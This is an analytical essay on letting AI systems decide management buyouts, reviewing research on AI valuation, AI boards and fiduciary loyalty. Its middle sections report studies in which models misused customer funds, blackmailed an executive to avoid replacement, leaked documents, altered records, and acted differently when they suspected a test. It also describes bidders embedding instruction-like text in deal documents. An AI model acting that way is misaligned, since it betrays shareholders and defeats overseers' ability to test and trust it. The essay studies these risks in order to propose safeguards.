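If the company does not specify an attitude to risk, an AI decider will have one anyway. Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment related decisions* (2026) describes experiments in which newer models were less swayed than older ones by irrelevant wording (framing) or irrelevant numbers (anchoring), but much more averse to losses. A system with that aversion would lean towards the certain $35 even when the gamble was worth more on average. Some shareholders would approve of that caution, but nobody would have deliberately chosen it for them.

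Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, shows that irrelevant information can sway a model's choices even when its predictions stay accurate. Models chose between a safe and a risky asset after viewing images unrelated to the payoffs, and separately estimated the probability that the risky asset was good. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the probability estimates, which stayed close to the statistically correct ones. An auditor who checked only a system's forecasts would therefore miss the problem. The auditor could find it by having the system make the final decision repeatedly, with irrelevant details of the file changed each time.

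The line between prediction and judgment is not perfectly clear. A system could survey shareholders, or study how they have voted, and predict which outcome they would prefer. This would help a board that did not know what its shareholders wanted, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the pension fund's preferences against the retired employee's. Agrawal and colleagues show in their model that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved the result, so a company's choice to delegate a decision is weak evidence that it should.

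### How well people judge deals

Most research on the quality of human deal-making concerns buyers, because the change in the buyer's share price on the day of the announcement is a rough measure of how good the deal is. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, found that shareholders of acquiring companies lost $240 billion around announcements between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. A few very large losses by highly valued companies accounted for the total, and without them the acquirers' shareholders would have gained.

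Overconfidence explains some of the bad purchases. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, classified chief executives as overconfident partly by whether they kept too much of their own wealth in their company's shares when they could have diversified. The overconfident executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. Their companies' shares fell by 0.9% on average when they announced a deal, compared with 0.12% for the rest. This is partly good for the target's shareholders, who benefit when a buyer overpays in cash.

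The clearest evidence on the selling side concerns personal interests. Hartzell, Ofek and Yermack (2004), in *What's In It for Me?*, studied what chief executives received when they sold their companies. Some negotiated special bonuses or larger severance payments, and shareholders tended to receive lower premiums when the chief executive got unusual personal benefits. This is a correlation, and a weak company might both attract a low premium and have a chief executive anxious for a payoff.

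Boards rely on fairness opinions to check the price, but the bank that writes the opinion often earns most of its fee only if the deal closes. *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) found that 80% of targets and 37% of acquirers obtained one. Acquirers with an opinion paid lower premiums, yet investors reacted worse to their deals, so it is unclear how much the opinions helped. *Information Production by Investment Banks* (Cain and Denis, 2013) did not find that success fees made the banks' valuations less accurate, so the incentive may affect the figures less than critics assume. A wide valuation range may do more harm, because it lets an honest banker approve almost any plausible price.

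In a management buyout, the executives who know the company best are on the buyer's side. *Earnings Management Preceding Management Buyout Offers* (Perry and Williams, 1994) examined 175 such deals from the 1980s and found signs that managers had used accounting choices to lower reported profits in the year before they bid. An AI system that read all the company's published accounts would start from the same lowered figures as the board, unless it could detect the pattern. *The Effects of Management Buyouts on Operating Performance and Value* (Kaplan, 1989) followed 76 large buyouts. From two months before the announcement until the company was next sold or listed, its value rose by a median of 77% more than the market. Kaplan attributed the gain mainly to better incentives for managers, not to hidden information, but the former shareholders still received only the part included in the buyout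 premium.

The 2013 buyout of the computer maker Dell shows how far expert valuations can differ. Michael Dell, the founder, and the investment firm Silver Lake paid $13.75 a share. Some shareholders asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to determine the fair value of their shares. The shareholders' expert valued them at $28.61 each and the company's expert at $12.68, both using discounted cash flow. The judge decided on $17.62, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2017 because the judge had given too little weight to the deal price. The experts and judges all had months to study the case, far longer than a board normally gets.

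An AI system could therefore do better than human boards in several respects. But none of these studies measures how often a board accepts an offer it should have refused, so there is no human success rate to compare an AI system with.

### AI boards and AI chief executives

In 2025, researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton ran the most direct comparison of human and AI boards. According to *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots received the same agenda and papers, and each held a two-hour meeting. Independent human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, depth of exploration and fairness of process.

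The AI board did better on almost everything. Assessors wrote that the human boards had "hesitated and circled around options" and made little use of the documents. The AI board cited figures from the documents, reconciled discrepancies between them and turned its choices into specific actions. It did worse on the informal and interpersonal side of governance. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, INSEAD's summary of the experiment, describes AI boards as planning tools that can test options and reveal blind spots, rather than as replacements for people.

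The experiment is good evidence that AI systems prepare more thoroughly than busy executives, but weaker evidence about buyouts. It tested one AI board on one business case, and the assessors rated the discussion and the plan it produced, not how the plan worked in practice. AI systems gave some of the ratings, and they may favour the orderly text that AI systems write. Clear and rapid resolution is not always good in a sale, as the Trans Union case shows. The AI board also did not have to deal with a bidder or face shareholders afterwards.

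Valery Yakubovich, who led the Wharton side, told Stern that he could not foresee a time when people would be sure AI would act without major or obvious mistakes. He is especially concerned that a single mistake can escalate, and he sees a continuing role for people in the right place to catch it. In a buyout, that check would be useful before signing, since a merger agreement is hard to undo.

An earlier test of an AI chief executive is now mainly of historical interest, because the model it used, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is several generations old and its failures are little guide to how current systems would perform. Between February and July 2024, 344 people played a simulation of the car industry, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). GPT-4o played the same game, and the researchers compared it with the best two students and best two managers, as heise online's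 *AI as boss* explains. Each round offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions, and players tried to raise the company's market value without getting dismissed by a virtual board. GPT-4o beat the people on most measures, including profitability and market share. But it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic, and the virtual board dismissed it sooner, Business Insider reported.

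A more lasting criticism of such tests is that games supply accurate data and a stable definition of winning. Executives outside the laboratory face problems that keep changing, and they often have too little information or wrong information, as Stadler and Reeves (2025) point out in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*. A company that receives an offer has to rely on forecasts from managers with their own interests and on what the bidder chooses to reveal.

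### Valuation and deal work

Other tests cover the tasks that a board's decision depends on. For *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to build 100 tasks of the kind senior bankers give to juniors, 62 of them on mergers and acquisitions. An AI agent had to search company filings and market data, then produce spreadsheets, slides and memos. The tasks took people five hours on average and up to 21 hours. An automated grader checked each result against about 150 criteria written by bankers, and its verdicts matched the bankers' verdicts about as closely as those matched one another.

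The best of nine models, GPT-5.4, produced acceptable work on 16% of tasks, meaning roughly that a banker would make only light edits. The bankers considered none of the output ready to send unedited, though more than half said they would use it as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. The errors could mislead a board. In one merger model, the agent added $75 million of cost savings to revenue, and one sales document gave a company's annual revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201 billion on the next.

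Those models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones perform better. In September 2026, Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* reported results on 160 tasks designed with bankers from firms including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. The leading agent, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 71.3% correctly on the first attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69.3%. The older Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 11.9%. In a sample task, the agent has to edit a merger model and produce eight figures. It fails the task if any figure is wrong.

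The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Lau and colleagues put the average banking task in Mercor's benchmark at about 1.4 hours of human work, and much of the benchmark tests for exact answers to narrow instructions. Mercor stresses that experts must still review the output, but it has a commercial reason to do so because it sells evaluations by its network of bankers. Still, the improvement within one model family suggests that mechanical errors are becoming a weaker objection to AI advice. Neither benchmark covers the choice of a discount rate as a board would face it, where several rates are defensible and a change of one percentage point in either direction reverses the recommendation.

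Studies of AI valuation give mixed results. *Generative AI as a tool for bank valuation analysis* (2026) compared ChatGPT's valuations of banks with human analysis. ChatGPT's results were close to the human ones for large banks when the researchers supplied explicit formulas and assumptions, but less reliable for small banks and complex models. Supplying the assumptions removes much of the difficulty, since most of the dispute over the $35 offer is about which assumptions to use. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity as stock pickers. They found recurring faults in reasoning, including financial misconceptions, errors carried from one step to the next and reliance on outdated information.

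Forecasting a company's earnings is closer to what a buyout valuation needs. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), the strongest models that forecast directly from company filings beat the median individual analyst about 40% to 43% of the time, and the best analyst 22% to 25% of the time. When the researchers also gave the models the analysts' consensus, the share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41.1% to 59.5%, but the forecasts became less accurate at predicting actual earnings. If management's forecasts influence models in a similar way, an AI adviser that receives them could repeat management's view while appearing to confirm it independently.

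### Predicting whether a deal will close

Jajal and colleagues offer the most relevant evidence on forecasting deals. Their system reads the merger agreement, regulatory filings, shareholder records and the history of similar deals. Twelve AI agents each analyze one aspect, such as financing or antitrust risk, and another model combines their findings into probabilities that the deal will close as announced, draw a higher bid or collapse. The researchers trained that model, a version of GPT-4o, on 1,244 past deals, using explanations of which early signs had mattered, written with hindsight. They tested it on 404 later deals in 42 countries.

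They scored the forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. They gave good and bad outcomes equal total weight. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The trained system scored 0.151, a conventional machine-learning model scored 0.186, and probabilities inferred from share prices scored 0.199 after statistical correction. General models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, received the same information without the special training and did worse, scoring 0.201 to 0.259.

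This result is notable because investors with large sums at stake set those share prices. It suggests that training on past deals can give a model a skill that general ability alone did not supply. But the best score comes from a test that counts both a completed deal and a higher bid as good outcomes. Only about 3% of the test deals, roughly a dozen, drew a higher bid, so the score is weak evidence that the system can predict one, and the chance of a higher bid matters most to a board thinking of refusing. The system also works on deals that boards have already approved, so it can estimate whether a sale will go through but not whether the company should be sold. The researchers use it to support human investors rather than to trade by itself.

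Another problem with testing AI on past deals is that a model may have read about a deal's outcome during training, which makes its apparent forecast partly a memory. *AI-Assisted Forecasts in Discounted Cash Flow Valuation* (2026) treats this look-ahead bias as a key concern when analysts use language models to form valuation assumptions. Jajal and colleagues avoided it by using only models whose training data ended before the test deals began, and by excluding the open web. If a vendor shows a board how well its system would have judged famous past takeovers, the results prove very little unless the vendor took similar precautions.

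### Running a company and bargaining

To judge whether to sell, a board must also estimate how the company would do if it stayed independent, so tests of AI as a manager are relevant. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models a simulated software start-up to run for 500 days. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) placed eight AI-run companies in one market, also for 500 days. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had models run a coffee roaster for 90 days while bargaining with growers, retailers and a competing roaster, all run by AI. Each team compared the models with a simple program that followed fixed rules.

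| Test | Measure | Best AI results | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Final cash, from a start of $1 million (best of three runs) | Claude Fable 5: $12.6 million; GPT-5.6 Sol: $11.3 million | $15.8 million |
| Yan and colleagues | Average gain or loss in value | GPT-6 Astra: $117,000 gain; GPT-5.6 Sol: $98,000 gain | $47,000 loss |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Average net income | Claude Sonnet 5.5: $15,900; GPT-6 Astra: $14,400 | $3,200 |

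The results behind these averages varied widely. In the start-up simulation, only three of the 16 models finished any run with more than their starting cash. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run put it second, but it went bankrupt in its other two. In the eight-company market, five of the eight models did worse than the fixed rules. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested eleven models as finance chiefs over 132 simulated months, and only 16% of the runs survived to the end. A shareholder whose company is for sale gets only one outcome, so an average or best result is the wrong measure of how much to trust a system.

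The fixed rules had an advantage in two of these tests. Chen and colleagues tried many versions of their rules and reported the best, and Yan and colleagues selected theirs after trials in 75 simulated worlds. The AI models had no such practice. Their losses show that they had room to improve, but not that a human chief executive would have beaten the models, since none of the three comparisons included people.

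The coffee test comes closest to negotiating a deal. Companies haggled through repeated offers and messages, and the most successful models sold at higher prices. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also bought its beans for far less than the others did. But the companies it bargained with ran on the same model at a lower setting, so it may not do as well against an experienced human bidder with lawyers and a reason to bluff. A board also sells the company only once, so it can't make up for a mistake in the next sale, as is easy to do with coffee deliveries.

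The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives a broader measure of AI's ability to do paid work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to complete, and an agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is more than a year old and newer models have replaced the agents tested, so it is a poor basis for a permanent rule on what AI may decide. The projects also come with a client's brief and a finished example for comparison, whereas a board considering an offer has neither.

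### Whether better prediction should carry the decision

Those who would let the better forecaster decide can point out that directors rarely disagree about goals as openly as the theory suggests. They argue about whether the forecasts are realistic and whether another buyer exists. If a system could reliably put the chance of a rival bid at 5%, almost any shareholder would find it hard to defend refusing the $35 offer in the hope of $42, and at 95% they would find it equally hard to defend accepting. The choice of goals decides the matter only between those extremes, and better forecasts should leave fewer cases in that range.

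Supporters of AI decision-making can also cite a long line of research outside business. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health and behaviour with those of a formula or statistical rule. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. Those experts often saw far more cases than a director sees buyouts, so directors may do no better. But health researchers could check thousands of similar predictions against clear results, which is harder to do with buyouts.

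Opponents rest their case on the difference between predicting outcomes and judging whether to accept an offer. A system can learn to predict cash flows and which deals will close because later events show whether it was right, but no dataset marks past sales as right or wrong. *Business Arena* (2026) describes the same difficulty in designing tests. Real markets have hidden information and no single correct path, while simulations that are easy to score leave out much of what makes business hard. The higher an AI system scores on such a test, the more reason there is to check what the testers left out.

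This objection applies to directors too. They do not learn the answers either, and most of them sell very few companies in a career. If an AI system cannot prove its skill without a clear score, then a board cannot prove that it has learned from experience. The objection is therefore a reason for caution about claims that AI is better, but it does not show that boards judge offers well. A board can still provide a discussion in which people notice that a case is unlike earlier ones. AI systems may do that too, but the evidence so far comes from simulations whose designers chose the surprises.

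Even a system that predicts the company's value more accurately than any banker may still get a worse price if the bidder can predict the system's decisions. Suppose the system accepts any offer above its own valuation of $33.33. A bidder that learns this will offer $33.34, even if it would have paid $40. A bidder that can license the same model and get similar forecasts can also try thousands of offers privately before making one. The company could keep its instructions secret or tell the system to hold out for more, much as human boards conceal their lowest price, but human directors are harder to copy and question in advance.

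Researchers could run a fairer test by giving AI systems and panels of experienced directors the same papers on the day a real offer arrives, recording the forecasts and recommendations of both, and waiting for the outcome. Because the deals would be new, no model could have been trained on their outcomes. Offers that boards refused would be the most informative, because researchers could compare the rejected price with shareholders' returns over the next few years, whether the company went on trading or found another buyer. Testing bargaining as well would require some of the systems to negotiate with human bidders who had been allowed to practise against them.

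## Whether an AI system can be loyal, and to whom

An AI system could value a company correctly and still serve the wrong people. Some supporters of AI decision-making see little danger of this because software, unlike directors and managers, has no fees, job or friendships at stake in a sale.

Law professors Enriques and Zetzsche reply in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020) that this argument compares an imaginary perfect machine with real, imperfect people. Somebody has to choose the system, instruct it, supply its data and pay for it. If that person has a conflict of interest, the system's output will reflect it. They therefore want boards to ask who controls the software and what that person stands to gain.

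An AI system can favor managers without anyone writing dishonest code. Suppliers know who inside each company will choose between them, and they design products to suit that person, usually a manager, since heads of technology tend to report to the chief executive or the finance chief. On executive pay, for example, Enriques and Zetzsche expect software to find the package that best suits whoever controls the process, which may not be the best one for shareholders. They also fear that experienced directors, who learn to second-guess figures that a chief executive has selected, may not question the same figures when a supposedly objective machine presents them.

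Competition might solve the problem if a supplier could win business by building a reputation for serving shareholders. Enriques and Zetzsche doubt this, because software markets tend to end up with a few dominant suppliers. A good reputation is also least informative about a system that the supplier has tailored to one company with help from that company's managers. They go too far when they add that a company whose decision-makers already served shareholders perfectly would not need the technology, since a loyal board may still be badly informed.

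Other parts of their case are now dated. In 2020 they thought machines could not handle ethical questions, incomplete rules or complex negotiations, but current language models handle all three to some degree. The argument about conflicts of interest is less dated because it does not depend on what the machine can do.

### A management buyout

Suppose the managers of the company in the earlier example offer to buy it for $31 a share, and the board has left the decision to an AI system that accepts any price above its own valuation. An honest forecast of $100 million in free cash flow makes the company worth $33.33 a share, so the system rejects the offer.

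But the managers prepare the forecast. If they lower it by 8%, to $92 million, the valuation falls to $30.67 and the system accepts. The buyers then pay about $117 million less than the company is worth under the honest forecast. An 8% cut is easy to defend as caution, and the buyouts that Perry and Williams studied suggest that managers may start lowering the figures well before they bid.

If the managers also write the system's instructions, they can change its decision without altering the forecast. Raising the discount rate from 9% to 9.5% lowers the valuation to $30.77, which again turns a refusal into an acceptance. The managers could also tell the system to prefer bids that are certain to close, which favours buyers who already know the business.

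The AI system's supplier has its own reason not to point out a suspiciously low forecast, since doing so would risk losing a customer. After the deal, the managers will own the company and decide whether to renew the supplier's contract, while most of the shareholders who sold will have no further connection with the company.

A special committee could choose and instruct its own AI system, just as it hires its own bankers. The managers would then not control the system's contract or instructions, but they would still control some of its data, because the committee's advisers would depend on them for forecasts.

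Supporters of AI can fairly answer that moving a conflict of interest from directors to whoever controls an AI system's instructions may make it smaller. A company can set those instructions before any bidder appears, when nobody knows who would benefit from a higher discount rate, and it can log every later change. It cannot set or log a director's friendships in this way, and a judge would find a log easier to examine than a director's motives. An AI system could therefore be less conflicted than a board, provided that people outside the bidding group control the instructions and check the data.

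### What tests of loyal conduct have found

An AI system may not act loyally even when honest people set it up. Researchers began with the easier question of whether language models can recognize disloyalty. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) started with more than 18,000 recent US court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model split each opinion into situations, actions and the court's view of each action, and just over 500 opinions passed a quality filter. The study then tested whether that model and others could predict if the court had viewed each action favourably.

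Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. OpenAI's newest model at the time scored 78% and its predecessor 73%. A small model from 2020 scored only 27%, presumably because it could also answer "unsure". These scores are now outdated, and they were provisional even then because the top-scoring model had also prepared the test questions and paralegals had not yet checked them.

Nay's reason for running the test still matters. An adviser told only to maximize a client's expected wealth might take enormous risks with their retirement savings. Nobody can list every such mistake in advance, but an instruction to act as the client's fiduciary draws on what courts have worked out about such cases. A board could likewise tell a system to act as a fiduciary for all the shareholders, rather than only to get the highest price. This would help only if the system both recognizes the standard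 and acts on it.

Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy tested how twelve models behaved in a scenario based on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (*Chat Bankman-Fried*, 2024). Each model played the chief executive of a firm that held its customers' money. The instructions set the goal of maximizing the firm's revenue but allowed the firm to use that money only to carry out customers' orders. The head of the firm's trading division then asked for customers' money to cover a loan due the next day, without which the firm would close. The model could refuse, send half or send everything.

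The researchers ran the basic scenario 500 times per model. OpenAI's o1-preview misused the money in 10% of runs, two other models did so in 41% and 47%, and the remaining nine did so in 75% or more. GPT-4o misused it in nearly every run. Many models treated the misuse as one more risk to weigh against the possible gain, and only o1-preview applied fiduciary duty correctly.

Biancotti and colleagues then varied seven features of the scenario, such as the executive's attitude to risk and the strictness of regulation, in about 54,000 more runs per model. Models misused the money less often when the scenario had a cautious executive, a low expected profit or a regulated industry. The prospect of an internal audit, which normally restrains people, reduced misuse only in o1-preview.

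All twelve models date from between 2022 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The finding about descriptions is more useful here. The researchers could push GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo almost all the way towards honesty or misuse by changing only the wording of the scenario. This supports Enriques and Zetzsche, because whoever writes the instructions has considerable influence over whether the system behaves loyally.

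*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further by giving models a reason to act against their own company. Sixteen models from several developers worked as email agents at fictional companies. In the best-known version, the model was instructed to promote American interests. It then learned from internal emails that the company was changing its strategy, that a new system would replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

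Anthropic also tested the threat of replacement and the goal conflict separately. When the replacement had exactly the same goals as the model, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 almost never did. When the model faced no threat but its goal conflicted with the company's new direction, every model tested leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival, in between 4% and 100% of runs. With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, there was no blackmail and only a single leak.

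Both causes could easily arise in a buyout. A buyer often changes the target's strategy and may replace its software, and a system reading the merger documents would learn of both. An AI system may therefore have a stake in the deal, even though it has no salary to lose. Anthropic could not tell to what extent the models were protecting themselves, reasoning badly about the company's interests, or suspecting a trick, but the effect of the sale on shareholders would be the same in each case.

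The study also shows why it matters to whom a system is loyal. In the versions with a conflicting goal, the models stuck to their original instructions against the company's new leadership. Shareholders might welcome that if managers with a conflict of interest were trying to change the instructions, but not if an independent committee were correcting a mistake. A company would have to specify who may change the instructions and check that the system accepts changes only from those people.

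Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave almost no harmless way for a model to pursue its goal, and knew of no such misconduct in real use at the time. *From 8B to Frontier*, an outside follow-up covering 22 models from nine developers, concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had substantially reduced the problem in recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. That assessment revealed several problems, including this misconduct.

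Other forms of misconduct remain. In a 2026 follow-up to the original study, Anthropic looked more broadly at simulated workplaces and described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human who was standing in for someone else. These actions resemble the likely dangers in a sale more closely than blackmail does. A board would soon notice a threatening email but might never notice an entry the system had changed in a valuation file.

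### Boards made of several agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that a team of AI agents can behave worse than a single agent running on the same model. So if a company divides the work on an offer among several agents, as Jajal and colleagues' deal-forecasting system does with twelve, it can't assume they will keep one another honest.

In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had favoured. The single agent did all the work. In the team, a manager agent split the work among eight programmer agents that could not message one another.

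With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. But a model's conduct in one team was a poor guide to its conduct in another. In a second task, which set the popularity of recommended news articles against their accuracy, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

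Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software and to discover that it would harm patients. Even when they discovered the harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the news results less well.

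Work on a buyout could fail in the same way. One agent checks the valuation, another the financing and a third the contract. Each does its part well, but none examines why the company is for sale at this price.

The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with one agent that was responsible for the whole product's safety and could change any part of it. Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably helped. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics scores of Claude Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent. By analogy, a company with several AI agents could make one of them responsible for the shareholders' interests, with power to reopen any part of the analysis.

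The comparison with a board is loose because the programmer agents built separate parts of one product, whereas directors discuss the same question together. Each team also ran on a single Claude model, so the study does not show how a team of models from different developers would behave.

### Pressure from the user and from the bidder

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily with their users, could matter if a chief executive who badly wants the sale keeps asking until the system gives a more favorable answer, as Krafton's did. There is little evidence that sycophancy makes a system disloyal. Biancotti and colleagues expected the more sycophantic models to hand over customers' money more often, but found no significant link. They tested only twelve models, too few to rule one out, and the request came from a fictional colleague, not from the person operating the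 system. A special committee could still take the simple precaution of putting the question to several fresh copies of the system in neutral words and keeping every answer.

The bidder is a less obvious source of pressure. It writes much of what the target's system has to read, including the offer letter, the financing documents and often the first draft of the merger agreement. It could try to sway the system by slanting the emphasis in these documents or by including text meant to work as an instruction.

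Anthropic's leak scenario offers some evidence that outside messages can influence an AI system's actions. Models received an email that claimed to be from a rival company and asked for confidential documents. Some sent the documents despite having no specific evidence that the email was genuine, and Anthropic concluded that models can fall for scams much as people do. The email worked almost only when the model's goal already clashed with its own company's plans, because the email offered a way to pursue that goal. A bidder who knew the target system's instructions would therefore know which arguments to try.

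To limit the danger, the committee's staff could enter the price, conditions and sources of finance in a standard form, confirm them with the banks involved, and give the deciding system only that form. The system would then miss anything important that did not fit the form. The committee could also add slanted documents to a trial file and check whether the system's answer changed.

Both sides of a buyout may also use the same model. No study appears to have tested this, but it would follow naturally from the concentrated market that Enriques and Zetzsche expect. A law firm would normally refuse to act for both sides of a sale, even with separate teams. A model supplier serves thousands of customers and may not know that two of them are negotiating with each other. If it did know, it might value an investment firm that buys companies every year more than a target that will soon stop being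 an independent customer.

Keeping the two sides' files apart would protect confidential information, but both sides would still be using the same model. If it undervalues a certain kind of company, both sides will make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The error would help the bidder and hurt the target's shareholders. The two copies might also settle quickly on a price that both rate as fair, when loyalty in a sale requires the target's side to seek the highest price the bidder will pay.

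### Many handovers at once

The dangers above arise when a system serves the wrong person or goal in a particular deal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if no AI system ever betrayed anyone or tried to seize power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they cannot function without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, economies, cultures and states no longer depend on people, and people become less able to steer them.

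Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make faster and better decisions about investment, supply chains and resources, so companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind competitors that don't. They also expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will take over. A country could grow richer, and its people might at first live comfortably, while they lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, people could no longer afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses had outbid them for land and energy. Making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and the researchers know of no concrete, plausible plan that would.

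Suppose AI systems run most companies, manage most of the funds that own them, and approve the mergers between them. Each handover to AI might have made sense for the shareholders concerned, but together they could leave few occasions on which a person decides what a large company is for, and few people with enough practice to decide it well. Directors who still held a veto might no longer know how to use it. Buyout approvals would be a small part of this shift, but they decide who controls a company's assets.

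*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. That is a fair criticism of a forecast covering decades, but it is less reassuring in the short term, given how quickly AI systems have improved at investment bankers' work.

Another reply is that competition puts little pressure on this decision. A retailer that takes a week to approve each price change will lose customers to faster rivals, but a company sells itself only once, and a few more days of human deliberation rarely ruin the deal. If the law requires every company to get human approval for a buyout, none gains an advantage by dropping it, although companies can move to a state or country with looser rules. This reply weakens the prediction that boards will have to hand over buyout decisions. It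 also suggests that keeping people in charge of them would preserve some human influence with little sacrifice.

Shareholders of a company run by AI would also keep their legal rights, including the right to replace whoever runs it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that formal rights mean less when their holders depend on AI to understand what they own. Enriques and Zetzsche accept that machines might one day control managers better than people can, but a shorter version of their article, *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), adds that humans will by then have "more pressing issues to worry about than corporate governance".

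### Safeguards and their limits

Independent selection most directly addresses the problem that Enriques and Zetzsche identify. They suggest having a board committee oversee negotiations with software suppliers, review the settings of important algorithms and possibly have a say in what the company pays its own programmers. They would not let the committee choose technology in management's place, because that could slow the business down. This concern matters little in a buyout, where a special committee needs one system for a few months and can hire its own supplier. The committee would still need the company's data. It should ask for the original records and any forecasts managers made before they thought of bidding, and compare those with the later versions.

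Testing before use can reveal that a system misbehaves, but it cannot show that a system is safe. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. The gap is hard to interpret because a model's stated reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour, but a system could behave better in tests than in real use. In the online discussion of *From 8B to Frontier*, one participant says that the latest Claude and GPT models seem very good at telling tests from real use. A committee should therefore test the system on files that look like those of a real deal, including one in which the buyer plans to replace the system.

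Disclosing the instructions would show shareholders what the system was told to achieve. Enriques and Zetzsche oppose most new regulation of corporate technology as premature, but they make an exception for better disclosure of how companies govern it. If the company published the instructions before buyout negotiations, the bidder could read the minimum price and tailor its arguments to the other instructions. The committee could instead leave a dated copy with its lawyers, then publish it in the proxy statement after the parties have agreed on a price but before the shareholders vote.

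Shareholders who read an AI system's instructions should not assume that it followed them. When Anthropic added explicit bans to Claude Opus 4's instructions, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% of runs, but leaks fell only from 96% to 75%. A log of what the system read and did would be at least as informative as its instructions.

Using more than one system helps most when the systems have different weaknesses. A committee could give the same file to models from two developers and look into any disagreement. The committee would learn less from agreement, because models from every developer in Anthropic's study misbehaved in at least some of the same situations, and any error in the managers' forecast would affect both systems. The results on AI teams also suggest that the two systems should not only review each other's work. Each should report separately to a named person on the committee with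 the authority to stop the sale.

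## Who answers when the decision is wrong

When directors sell a company too cheaply, its shareholders can question them under oath, sue them, vote them out and embarrass them in public. An AI system has no savings or career to lose. Opponents of letting AI make these decisions therefore argue that a person has to make them, because otherwise nobody is accountable.

This argument has four parts, not all of which require a human to make the decision: compensation for the people harmed, deterrence of careless decisions, an explanation of what went wrong, and blame.

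Compensation requires a defendant with money. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach argues that when AI agents act, the law can work properly only if it can identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm, establish who had authority and, for financial transactions or serious risks, ensure that funds exist. A company or an insurer is usually better able to supply those funds than a director. In the management buyout described earlier, a forecast that was 8% too low cost the shareholders about $117 million, more than most directors could pay.

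An explanation requires a record and someone a court can order to produce it. Directors can testify, but often years later and after long talks with their lawyers. With an AI system, an expert could rerun the decision with one fact changed, such as a higher forecast, and see whether the answer changes. This works only if the company has kept the exact version of the model and all of its input. Human testimony still has an advantage over a model's output, because a person who lies under oath risks prosecution.

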